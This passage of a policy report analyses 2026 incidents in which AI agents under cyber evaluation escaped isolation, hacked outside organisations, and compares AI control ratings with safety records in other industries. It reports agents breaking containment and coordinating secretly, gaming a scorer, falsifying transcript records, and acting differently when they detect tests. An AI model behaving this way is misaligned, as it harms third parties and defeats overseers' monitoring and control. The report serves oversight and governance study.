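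Governments did little with the findings either. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Gujarat's factories had a stronger reason to respond, because their audits went to a regulator that could punish them. A frontier developer that receives a bad evaluation mostly risks harm to its reputation, and it may not worry much if few customers read the report.

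Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, by when, and why they reject the others. Evaluators who were still inside the company could then test each fix. If an auditor found Southwick's night shift unstaffed, a hospital could at least find out whether Southwick had since hired someone for it.

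## What did the 2026 incidents reveal about developers' controls?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's case is the best documented. Its staff saw warning signs about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company had monitors that could have given a clearer warning but was not running them on those tests. At Anthropic and Meta, the models had internet access that nobody had intended to give them. The companies mostly had the necessary technology, but their controls either did not apply to the work in which things went wrong or raised a warning that nobody acted on.

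### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated computer without internet access. For these tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents that later took part in the break-in ran on a research model OpenAI had no plans to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

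The trouble began during training in May, when agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An internal team observed both around May 26. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. On-call staff traced it to a cyber evaluation in which agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, and advised that the evaluation could continue. By July 4, agents were using that service so heavily that it crashed.

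On July 5, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and repaired it, and evaluations resumed on July 7. One team had seen the agents' message board in late May, and the on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response were unaware of the board and its significance. The responders therefore restarted the evaluations without dealing with the agents' habit of looking for flaws in the software.

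Agents regained internet access on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied some private data and code. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

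OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours later, and in that time agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, whose own evidence pointed to the same source. If the agents had stayed out of OpenAI's network, OpenAI might have learned about the break-in only when Hugging Face got in touch.

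### Which controls failed?

In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". The environment was in fact isolated, and OpenAI had tested and validated it, but the agents combined several previously unknown software flaws. A containment test can only reveal flaws that the tester is able to find, and these evaluations existed because the models might be very good at finding them.

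OpenAI's monitors, which check agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, did not run on these evaluations. Monitoring was especially needed there because the agents had been instructed to attack software and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

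OpenAI later tested its updated monitors and found that they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That alarm would have helped only if staff had reacted differently than they did in June. They might have, because the agents' reasoning was much more explicit than a network alert. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized". An engineer who read that would have found it harder to conclude that the evaluation could safely continue.

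Many of the agents also had tasks they could not complete. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI could have reduced the pressure on its agents by removing the unsolved tasks, but some may have been hard rather than impossible, and hard tasks are useful for measuring stronger models.

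The safeguards in OpenAI's public products might have prevented much of the damage. In a test after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's customers, but it also means that a regulator could have learned very little about OpenAI's internal evaluations from years of good behavior by ChatGPT.

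Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the many commentators who described the agents as "going rogue", because the phrase treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. The timeline largely supports him. The models' behavior was bad, and OpenAI describes it as misaligned, but the company chose the tasks, the safeguards and the date of the restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company initially understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". A security team that sees only a software flaw will consider its work finished once it has repaired the flaw.

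### Staff warnings and OpenAI's response

Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The earliest known warning from staff came from a team in late May, and neither of OpenAI's August reports explains whom that team told. If the team told nobody, OpenAI needs a clearer duty to report, but if it told a manager who took no action, staff need a way to go over that manager's head.

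OpenAI's two reports, both published on August 26, differ slightly on how much the company was at fault. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post says "should have". OpenAI is writing rules that tie each kind of warning sign to a required response. The rules will cover agents that try to get around a boundary or coordinate without permission. Had they been in place, the May and June sightings should both have led to escalation.

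A later warning had more effect. In September, OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Delaying a product is expensive, so this is some evidence that staff concerns can now influence decisions, at least when the public is watching.

In October, OpenAI faced criticism over how it treats its staff. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the company's latest firings expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and so sees the cases in which companies and their staff have fallen out. A firing is ambiguous evidence, because the company may have had a good reason for it. But employees who think they could be fired for raising a concern are less likely to raise one, and an escalation path works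 only if people use it. An auditor could ask what concerns dismissed safety staff had raised and how managers responded.

### What did the outside investigators examine?

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

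They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers honestly, but OpenAI's version did not. They could therefore have passed with answers they had worked out within hours, days before the attack.

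Agents often recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to join, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have had plenty of evidence of the attack. But about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had successfully altered its logs afterward, but could not rule this out. An auditor who relies on a developer's logs would need to check whether agents could have changed them.

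The investigation covered the agents' conduct much better than OpenAI's. It mostly concerned July 7 to 13, and it excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. So the outside investigators never assessed why the May warning did not reach the right people, or why staff let the evaluation run in June. Those are the most important questions about OpenAI's ability to control its systems, and the main source for the answers is OpenAI's own account.

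The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had used. METR found that its analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that they had lied. The work used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

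People disagree about how much trust such an arrangement deserves. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praises OpenAI for sharing so much so early. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the basic terms of the engagement, and it commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. METR also disclosed that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

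METR deserves credit for this frankness, and it stands by its conclusions. The arrangement worked fairly well for describing what the agents did, because the investigators could read the agents' unredacted reasoning and publish embarrassing findings. It would work poorly for finding out whether a manager had ignored a warning. For that, an investigator would need the power to choose the questions, interview staff and see internal messages, whether or not the company agreed.

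### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to look at their own tests. Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. It first reported break-ins at three organizations and later raised the count to four incidents, including the January case involving Claude Opus 4.6 that it had missed until August.

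In an assessment published in September, Anthropic explained that the models in the four incidents had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

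Meta disclosed that a configuration error had let one of its models reach the internet during a test and that the model had hacked another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test. According to ABC News, the startup Irregular was running the tests for both Meta and Google. A spokesperson for Irregular said the Meta case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

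One supplier's mistake could therefore expose more than one developer at once. The pharmacy example had the same problem, because the monitor and the pharmacist relied on the same record. If three developers all used a specialist firm for their most dangerous tests, a regulator might count three separate safeguards when a single error could defeat all of them. Outside evaluators can find problems in a developer's controls but can also introduce some, which complicates the case for using them. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar failure in its own cyber testing that summer.

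The table splits OpenAI's case into three stages, because different controls failed at each.

| Case | Control said to exist | Did it cover the activity? | Did a signal appear? | Did anyone escalate it? | Who discovered the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | Isolated training environments | Yes, but agents got around it | Yes, staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Not to the leaders of the July response | An internal team |
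| OpenAI, June 26 to July 7 | Isolation; security monitoring | Yes | Yes, on June 27 and July 5 | Yes, but staff let the evaluation continue in June and restarted testing in July | Security staff |
| OpenAI, July 8 to 20 | Isolation; security monitoring; monitors that read agents' reasoning | The reasoning monitors did not | Not until July 19 | Yes, within hours | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI then identified its own agents |
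| Anthropic, four incidents | A simulated environment | No, an error had connected it to the internet | Yes, the models saw evidence that the systems were real | Not in time; one case took about seven months to find | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | A closed test environment run by a contractor | No, because of an error | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Meta disclosed it |
| Google, May | A test run by a contractor | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Google disclosed it after a Wall Street Journal inquiry |

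OpenAI has published enough for outsiders to see where its escalation failed. Google's row has gaps, so readers can't tell whether the company noticed its break-ins within an hour or only months later.

OpenAI's models had to defeat working isolation to reach the internet, whereas the models in the Anthropic and Meta cases already had a connection. OpenAI's case is therefore more alarming as evidence of what models can do. The other two are more discouraging as evidence of basic care, because a configuration error is much easier to find than an unknown software flaw.

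### What would have caught these problems beforehand?

A hospital or regulator examining these developers in the spring of 2026 could have reviewed their documents, tested their controls in operation, or watched for bad results.

| Weakness | Review of documents | Test of live controls | Watch on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the evaluations | Yes, if OpenAI listed each kind of work with its monitors | Yes | No |
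| OpenAI's isolation had unknown flaws | No | Perhaps, though OpenAI's own tests missed them | Yes, from late May, but only inside OpenAI |
| On-call staff let a suspicious evaluation continue | Only if the procedure was visibly lax | Yes, with a realistic drill | Probably not before the break-in |
| Many of OpenAI's tasks were probably impossible | Yes | No | Yes, no model had solved 198 of them |
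| The Anthropic and Meta tests had internet access | Probably not | Yes | Only after the first break-in |

A review of documents would have revealed more problems than its reputation suggests. The creators of OpenAI's evaluation had estimated that 30 to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, so a careful reader could have asked what a persistent agent would do with those programs. A reader who asked which work was unmonitored might also have found the gap in coverage. But the documents would have described the Anthropic and Meta tests as the companies believed them to be, and could not have shown how OpenAI's staff would respond to an unclear alert.

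Testing the live controls would have been the best way to find the configuration errors. Before each evaluation began, someone could have checked whether the environment could reach anything outside it. Planting a violation in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations would also have exposed the missing monitors, because the violation would have gone undetected.

Testing the on-call staff would have been harder. On June 27 they noticed the activity and traced it to the right evaluation, but wrongly decided that strange behavior was acceptable in a test that was supposed to involve hacking. If a tester had planted an obvious break-in, they might well have stopped it and passed. A useful drill would have had to give them an alert with a plausible innocent explanation.

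Before July, an outsider watching OpenAI's results, or the whole industry's, would have seen little. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Booth reported that observers considered it the first real case of a long-feared loss of control. Later disclosures showed that an Anthropic model had broken into a real system in January and that a Google model had done so in May. If the companies had reported those cases promptly, OpenAI would have had a good reason to check its own cyber tests before the summer.

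Monitoring results could have worked very well inside OpenAI. The company later found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Staff could also have read a random sample of the July evaluations. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and staff had read 100 of their transcripts, they would have had about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 700 agents in the attack. Six hours after the first message on the main board, only 76 agents had posted there, so the same sample would have had about a one-in-three chance of including one of them. The attack on Hugging Face had not yet begun at that point.

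These judgments benefit from hindsight. A reviewer in the spring would have had hundreds of other possible weaknesses to investigate, and might have spent the time on one that never caused trouble.

### Do disclosed incidents count against a developer?

A developer could reply, with good reason, that its disclosed incidents show how well it looks for them. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after the break-in and published a detailed account of its own mistakes. Anthropic found its January incident because it went back and searched.

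But being able to find an incident months later doesn't mean a developer can stop one. Anthropic's search was useful, but it also showed that nobody at the company had noticed a real break-in for about seven months. OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. A developer can't stop its agent's attack if it doesn't know the attack has happened. A regulator could credit Anthropic for the search and still count the delay against it.

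A company can also be more candid about some incidents than others. On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. It did not access personal information, but Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident, according to ABC News. Albanese made the incident public himself after a call with Altman. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no evidence that the sites had been compromised.

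The time a company took to discover an incident is more informative than the number of incidents it disclosed, provided the regulator also asks how the company searched. Google disclosed three break-ins and Meta disclosed one, but there may have been others that the companies hadn't found. A hospital choosing between the two could ask how many past tests each company had re-examined, over what period, and whether anyone outside the company had checked a sample.

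## When have control ratings and results diverged in other industries?

The 2026 incidents involved a handful of companies over a few months, which is too little evidence to show when a regulator can rely on a good safety record or a good control rating. Older industries have longer histories. This section uses five cases, from oil refining, medicine, accounting, banking and pollution control, to compare how well organizations seemed to manage their risks with what happened to them.

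### The refinery with the "best ever" injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. The level gauge wrongly showed the liquid falling, and a backup alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

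The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), based on 370 interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, found that BP had judged the refinery's safety largely by its injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year. In July 2004 the site's managers presented a "best ever" rate to a senior executive. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

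The injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of a major explosion because it mostly measured slips, falls and other minor accidents. Suppose a refinery reduces its injuries from 20 a year to 15 by enforcing the use of handrails and seat belts, while worn equipment raises the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1% to 2%. In any given year, there is still a 98% chance that no explosion will occur and the refinery's record will show only the drop in injuries.

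BP also counted leaks, which are much more closely related to the danger that killed people. Texas City had 399 leaks in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. If every leak had the same small chance of causing a disaster, the risk rose by about 52% in two years. The same vent system had released flammable material eight times before, and BP had investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. So the refinery's track record contained a warning, but the only safety measure that counted toward managers' bonuses in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate.

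People who examined the refinery's controls had also warned of a disaster. A 2002 internal study reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found an "exceptional degree of fear" of catastrophe. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion predicted that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. BP's executives had considered intervening, but did not because the injury rate had improved.

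The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. It had inspected Texas City after earlier deaths but had not recognized the risk of a catastrophe. After the explosion, it found 301 willful violations there, and BP paid a $21 million fine.

At the safety board's urging, BP then commissioned a review from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. The panel visited all five of BP's US refineries, surveyed their workers and sent in technical consultants. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions, and that other companies made the same mistake. BP's own audits had not corrected the mistake because they mainly checked whether legally required safety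 systems existed, not whether they worked.

The Baker Panel wanted companies to track signs of control as well, such as overdue equipment inspections, but these figures were misleading too. BP's data showed almost no overdue inspections at its Cherry Point refinery, yet the panel's consultants found several overdue vessels and many overdue pipe inspections there. The totals also depended on what BP counted. At the end of 2004, its Whiting refinery had 881 overdue piping systems, or 60,030 overdue measurement points. An AI developer's coverage figure could also vary with what the developer counts.

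### Accredited hospitals and their patients

US hospitals have to pass a review to receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. About three-quarters pay a private accreditor, usually The Joint Commission, and state agencies inspect the rest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 reviewed by state agencies. It used the records of more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over, admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for differences between the patients and between the hospitals.

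| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | Below 0.001 |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Patients' rating of the hospital, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | Below 0.001 |

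Lam and colleagues tested four main outcomes, so they required a P value below 0.0125 before calling a difference significant. Only medical readmissions met that standard, and they concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. That is a fair conclusion under their rule, but the data do not show that the difference in medical deaths was zero. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, or one to eight fewer deaths per 1,000 patients at accredited hospitals. A patient would still learn little about a particular hospital from its accreditation.

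The inspections may explain part of this, because surveyors looked mostly at whether a hospital had suitable staff, equipment and procedures, and less at whether its patients recovered. Earlier research had linked accreditation to better care, but much of it measured procedures that The Joint Commission emphasizes. For example, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) judged hospitals on 16 publicly reported measures of care, and four of the five researchers worked for The Joint Commission.

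However, every hospital in the study had undergone some kind of review, so it could compare private accreditation only with state inspection. If both prevented many deaths, the comparison would still show little difference between them. Including hospitals that no reviewer would approve could have settled this, but the sample had none.

Other researchers have found more encouraging results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit and five found none. Pellegrini (2019), in a response to Lam and colleagues, cites a larger count in which 135 of 170 articles favored accreditation or certification. These counts weight weak and strong studies equally, and journals may be more willing to publish favorable results. The review's more useful finding is that, in some studies, patients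 died less often at hospitals that complied closely with the accreditor's standards than at those that complied poorly. A detailed score may therefore predict results better than a certificate that nearly every hospital holds.

The choice of accreditor seems to matter even less. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by two different organizations on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in only one, deaths from heart failure. If the accreditors were equally good and the outcomes were independent, 24 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one such difference by chance.

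### Companies that had to correct their accounts

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after accounting scandals, requires public companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting. A company must disclose any "material weakness", the most serious kind of control deficiency. These reports are control ratings, and they can publicly turn out to be wrong when a company later has to restate (correct and republish) its accounts.

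Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts because of underlying control weaknesses. Only a minority had acknowledged those weaknesses when they published the wrong figures, and that share fell over time. Companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to report their weaknesses, although their potential investors had the most reason to want this information.

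In a later study, which the American Accounting Association summarized, 134 (20%) of the 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010 had reported a material weakness in their controls beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 later acknowledged one. Regulators had noticed that companies were reporting fewer weaknesses each year and wondered whether controls had improved or companies had stopped admitting to problems. One of the researchers thought the study gave some support to the second explanation.

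Both studies began with companies whose accounts had failed, so these figures do not mean that 80% of clean reports were wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have a serious weakness, and 20 of them report it. The other 980 companies publish clean reports, of which 80, or about 8%, hide a weakness. A clean report is correct 92% of the time, but 90% of all the companies are sound, so it gives an investor little new information. An admitted weakness would be far more informative, as long as few sound companies reported one by mistake. Similarly, an incident is more informative than a year without one.

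*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that disclosed a weakness only after amending their first report with 344 that disclosed one straight away. The companies that amended their reports tended to be larger and to use one of the four biggest audit firms. A larger share of what they paid their auditors was also for work other than the audit. An auditor who hopes to sell more services may hesitate to criticize the client, but large companies are also more complicated to audit, so the fees may not explain the missed weaknesses.

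### The supervisors who saw the problem at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The Federal Reserve (2023), its main federal supervisor, reviewed what went wrong at the bank and in its own oversight from 2017 to March 8, 2023.

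The review blamed the bank's board and managers first, for failing to manage its risks. It also found that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew larger and more complex, and did not do enough to make the bank quickly fix the weaknesses they did identify. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, supervisors had noted clear mismanagement months before the collapse but had not appreciated how critical the risks had become.

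So the supervisors' evidence about the bank's controls was better than their decisions. Anyone looking only at results would have seen a growing bank that had not yet failed. The supervisors correctly saw that it was badly run, and their warnings could have predicted the failure, but nobody acted on them. A regulator with good evidence about an AI developer's controls could also fail to act on it, especially if the developer's products are popular and nobody has been hurt.

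Growth made the delay more harmful. The bank's assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. Suppose supervisors take nine months to examine a bank growing at that pace, then give it a year to correct what they find. By the deadline, the bank is about 2.6 times its original size, and the correction may no longer be enough. AI capabilities are growing much faster. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured, it will increase more than fiftyfold over the same 21 months.

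The review also argued that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, from bankregblog, finds these conclusions the most interesting in the review but also the vaguest. The Federal Reserve was judging itself, so it had a reason to prefer some explanations over others. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, a think tank commentary, accepts the criticism of the bank's managers and supervisors but disputes the blame that the review places on the looser rules of 2018. It attributes more to inflation and to the Federal Reserve's tightening of financial conditions. The review and the commentary agree that supervisors acted too slowly, so their disagreement matters more for banking law than for the choice between judging by capacity and judging by track record.

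### Planning rules that went with less pollution

Some US states require manufacturing plants to plan how they will reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, without telling them which methods to use or how large a reduction to make. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) tested whether this form of management-based regulation changed results. Plants under these rules cut their total toxic chemical releases more than other plants did and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

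This is some of the best evidence that making firms manage a risk can reduce it. But plants in the states with planning rules may also have faced more pressure to cut pollution for other reasons. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that when regulators can monitor plants better, reported releases could rise or fall, depending on whether the regulators can verify the figures. A plant that expects a check may pollute less, or it may report its releases more fully.

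A larger reduction over a few years also may not continue. A plant will probably find the cheapest reductions, such as fixing a wasteful process, when it writes its first plan, and find fewer in later ones. If it cuts releases by 20% under the first plan and finds nothing new after that, it will no longer improve faster than its neighbors, but it will keep the benefit for as long as it uses the better process. If the reductions depended on extra attention from managers, they could disappear once planning became routine. A regulator that wants to know whether a planning rule still works would therefore have to keep comparing plants for years after adopting it, and should look separately at how much they release and how fast they are improving.

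Texas City was subject to planning rules too. Federal regulations required the refinery to analyze its hazards, manage changes and maintain its equipment, and BP had staff to oversee this. The most likely reason for the different results is feedback. Managers of a plant that releases a chemical every day can see within months whether their plan is working, and the plant saves money when it buys or throws away less. A refinery that neglects its pipes saves money at first and may not have an explosion for years. Controlling a dangerous AI system is more like preventing the explosion, because a night shift adds to every budget but has no visible benefit in most months.

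### When do the two kinds of evidence disagree?

Five conditions could explain why an organization's control rating and its results diverge. None of them explains every case.

| Condition | Strongest case for it | Case that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm is rare | Texas City had no explosion on this scale for years while its equipment deteriorated | Deaths are common in hospitals, yet accreditation was only a weak guide to them |
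| The indicator measures a different hazard | BP used injury rates to judge the risk of explosions | Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had identified relevant weaknesses |
| The rating depends on documents | BP's audits checked that safety systems existed | Plants that had to write plans reduced their pollution |
| The organization grows fast | Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its supervisors' understanding | Texas City was an old refinery with a shrinking budget |
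| Assessors depend on those they assess | Companies that amended their control reports paid auditors more for other work | BP paid for the Baker Panel, which criticized it severely |

A rating that doesn't predict harm can stay in use longer when the harm is rare. If explosions had happened every month, BP would soon have noticed that its injury rate did not predict them. Hospital researchers had data on millions of patients, so they could detect a difference of less than one percentage point. Regulators of frontier AI could rely on a useless rating for years without finding out.

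An indicator can be right for one hazard and wrong for another. BP's low injury rates did mean that its workers were less likely to fall or crash a vehicle. The AI equivalent might be the rate at which a public chatbot gives offensive or false answers. A developer could lower that rate every month without reducing the chance that an internal agent breaks into another company's systems. The nearest equivalent to a refinery's leaks is probably an agent that gets outside the environment its developer intended, as OpenAI's did in May 2026. Counting those escapes would make more sense than counting complaints, though nobody has yet shown how well escapes predict a catastrophe.

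Paperwork becomes misleading when nobody compares it with the work. At Texas City, staff ticked off critical startup steps they had not completed, and managers approved an outdated procedure as current. The Nimrod's assessors also treated its safety case as a formality. But writing a document can change behavior if it leads someone to discover a problem that is cheap to fix, which may have happened in the pollution plants. A regulator should therefore ask what a developer changed because of its plan, since a developer that can't name anything probably wrote the plan to satisfy the regulator.

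By 2025 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations on Texas City, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). The closures show that the recipients responded, but not that refineries explode less often. Some of the changes should still help. All the people who died at Texas City were in or near temporary trailers, some of which stood close to the vent stack. New industry guidance described by the board bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, which protects people even if operators misread a gauge.

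An organization may change after someone has rated it, and fast growth is only one way this happens. Texas City's owners instead cut capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and the refinery's central training staff later fell from 28 people to eight. By then, an inspector's approval from the early 1990s would have been out of date. AI developers can change in both ways at once, by releasing more capable models while safety staff leave. Either change would be a good reason for a certificate to lapse under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose.

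The evidence is mixed on whether assessors are less reliable when the organizations they assess pay them. In Gujarat, environmental auditors became much more honest under reforms that included paying them from a central fund. But hospitals inspected by state agencies did no better on mortality than those that paid a private accreditor, so payment cannot fully explain the hospital results. The Baker Panel is a more direct counterexample. Carolyn Merritt, who led the safety board, thanked BP for funding the panel and still called its work thorough, independent and credible (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*). The panel had a single task, a public report, members with reputations to protect and no prospect of a contract the following year, so repeat business may be a greater danger than the payment itself.

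The cases also suggest a sixth condition, which is that companies or their staff stand to lose by reporting problems honestly. Companies that wanted to raise money from investors reported fewer weaknesses. At Texas City, a safety plan listed the risk that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. AI developers will also be tempted to underreport if regulators punish them for what they disclose.

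### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Some of these methods will not transfer to AI because there are too few frontier developers to compare statistically. Lam and colleagues had 4,400 hospitals, and the accounting study had 659 companies. Evidence about AI ratings will have to come from within companies, for instance from checking whether projects that score well in drills later have fewer oversteps.

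In other respects, AI is easier to study than a refinery. A developer can run an agent through the same task a thousand times and vary a single safeguard, whereas nobody can repeat the Texas City startup with one gauge changed. The developer can also keep a full record of what each agent did and test new monitors on past incidents. The older cases may therefore give too pessimistic a picture of the evidence that can be gathered on AI.

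The comparison with other industries is weakest where the thing being assessed can respond to the assessment. Measuring a corroded pipe does not change its thickness, but people in every industry behave better when an inspector is present, which is why The Joint Commission does not announce its visits. Leaving a test unannounced does not help with an AI model, because the model may detect the test from the wording of the task. All copies of a model are also likely to respond in much the same way, whereas an inspection at one hospital does not change how surgeons work at another.

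Suppose an agent oversteps its permissions in 2% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators will measure a rate of 0.2%. If customers use the agent a million times, it will overstep about 20,000 times, rather than the 2,000 the evaluators expected. Running a hundred times as many tests would only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong number. A larger sample can't remove bias at hospitals or refineries either, but inspectors there can measure the equipment directly.

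A regulator that judges capacity instead still faces this problem. A drill tests people and their tools, many of which are AI models. If an AI monitor can distinguish planted violations from real ones, it may flag 95% of the planted ones but miss half of the real ones. Staff who receive the alerts may also recognize a drill. Checking a random sample of ordinary work would help show how many real violations the monitor missed.

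A study design from health research could help measure the effect. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared mortality among Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals during Joint Commission inspections between 2008 and 2012 with mortality in the three weeks before and after each inspection. An AI evaluator could go further by giving an agent the same task many times and randomly adding or removing the details that make it look like a test. If the agent overstepped in 0.2% of the runs that looked like tests and 2% of the runs that looked like ordinary work, the evaluator would know that its official score understated the rate of overstepping in ordinary work by a factor of about ten. If the two rates matched, the score would deserve more trust, although the agent might have recognized both versions as tests.

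## How can a regime combine both kinds of evidence?

US nuclear regulators have assessed both plant operators' capacity for control and their track record since April 2000. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates every commercial reactor each quarter, and the rating largely determines what the NRC does next. Frontier AI has no equivalent, though several proposals would adopt parts of this approach.

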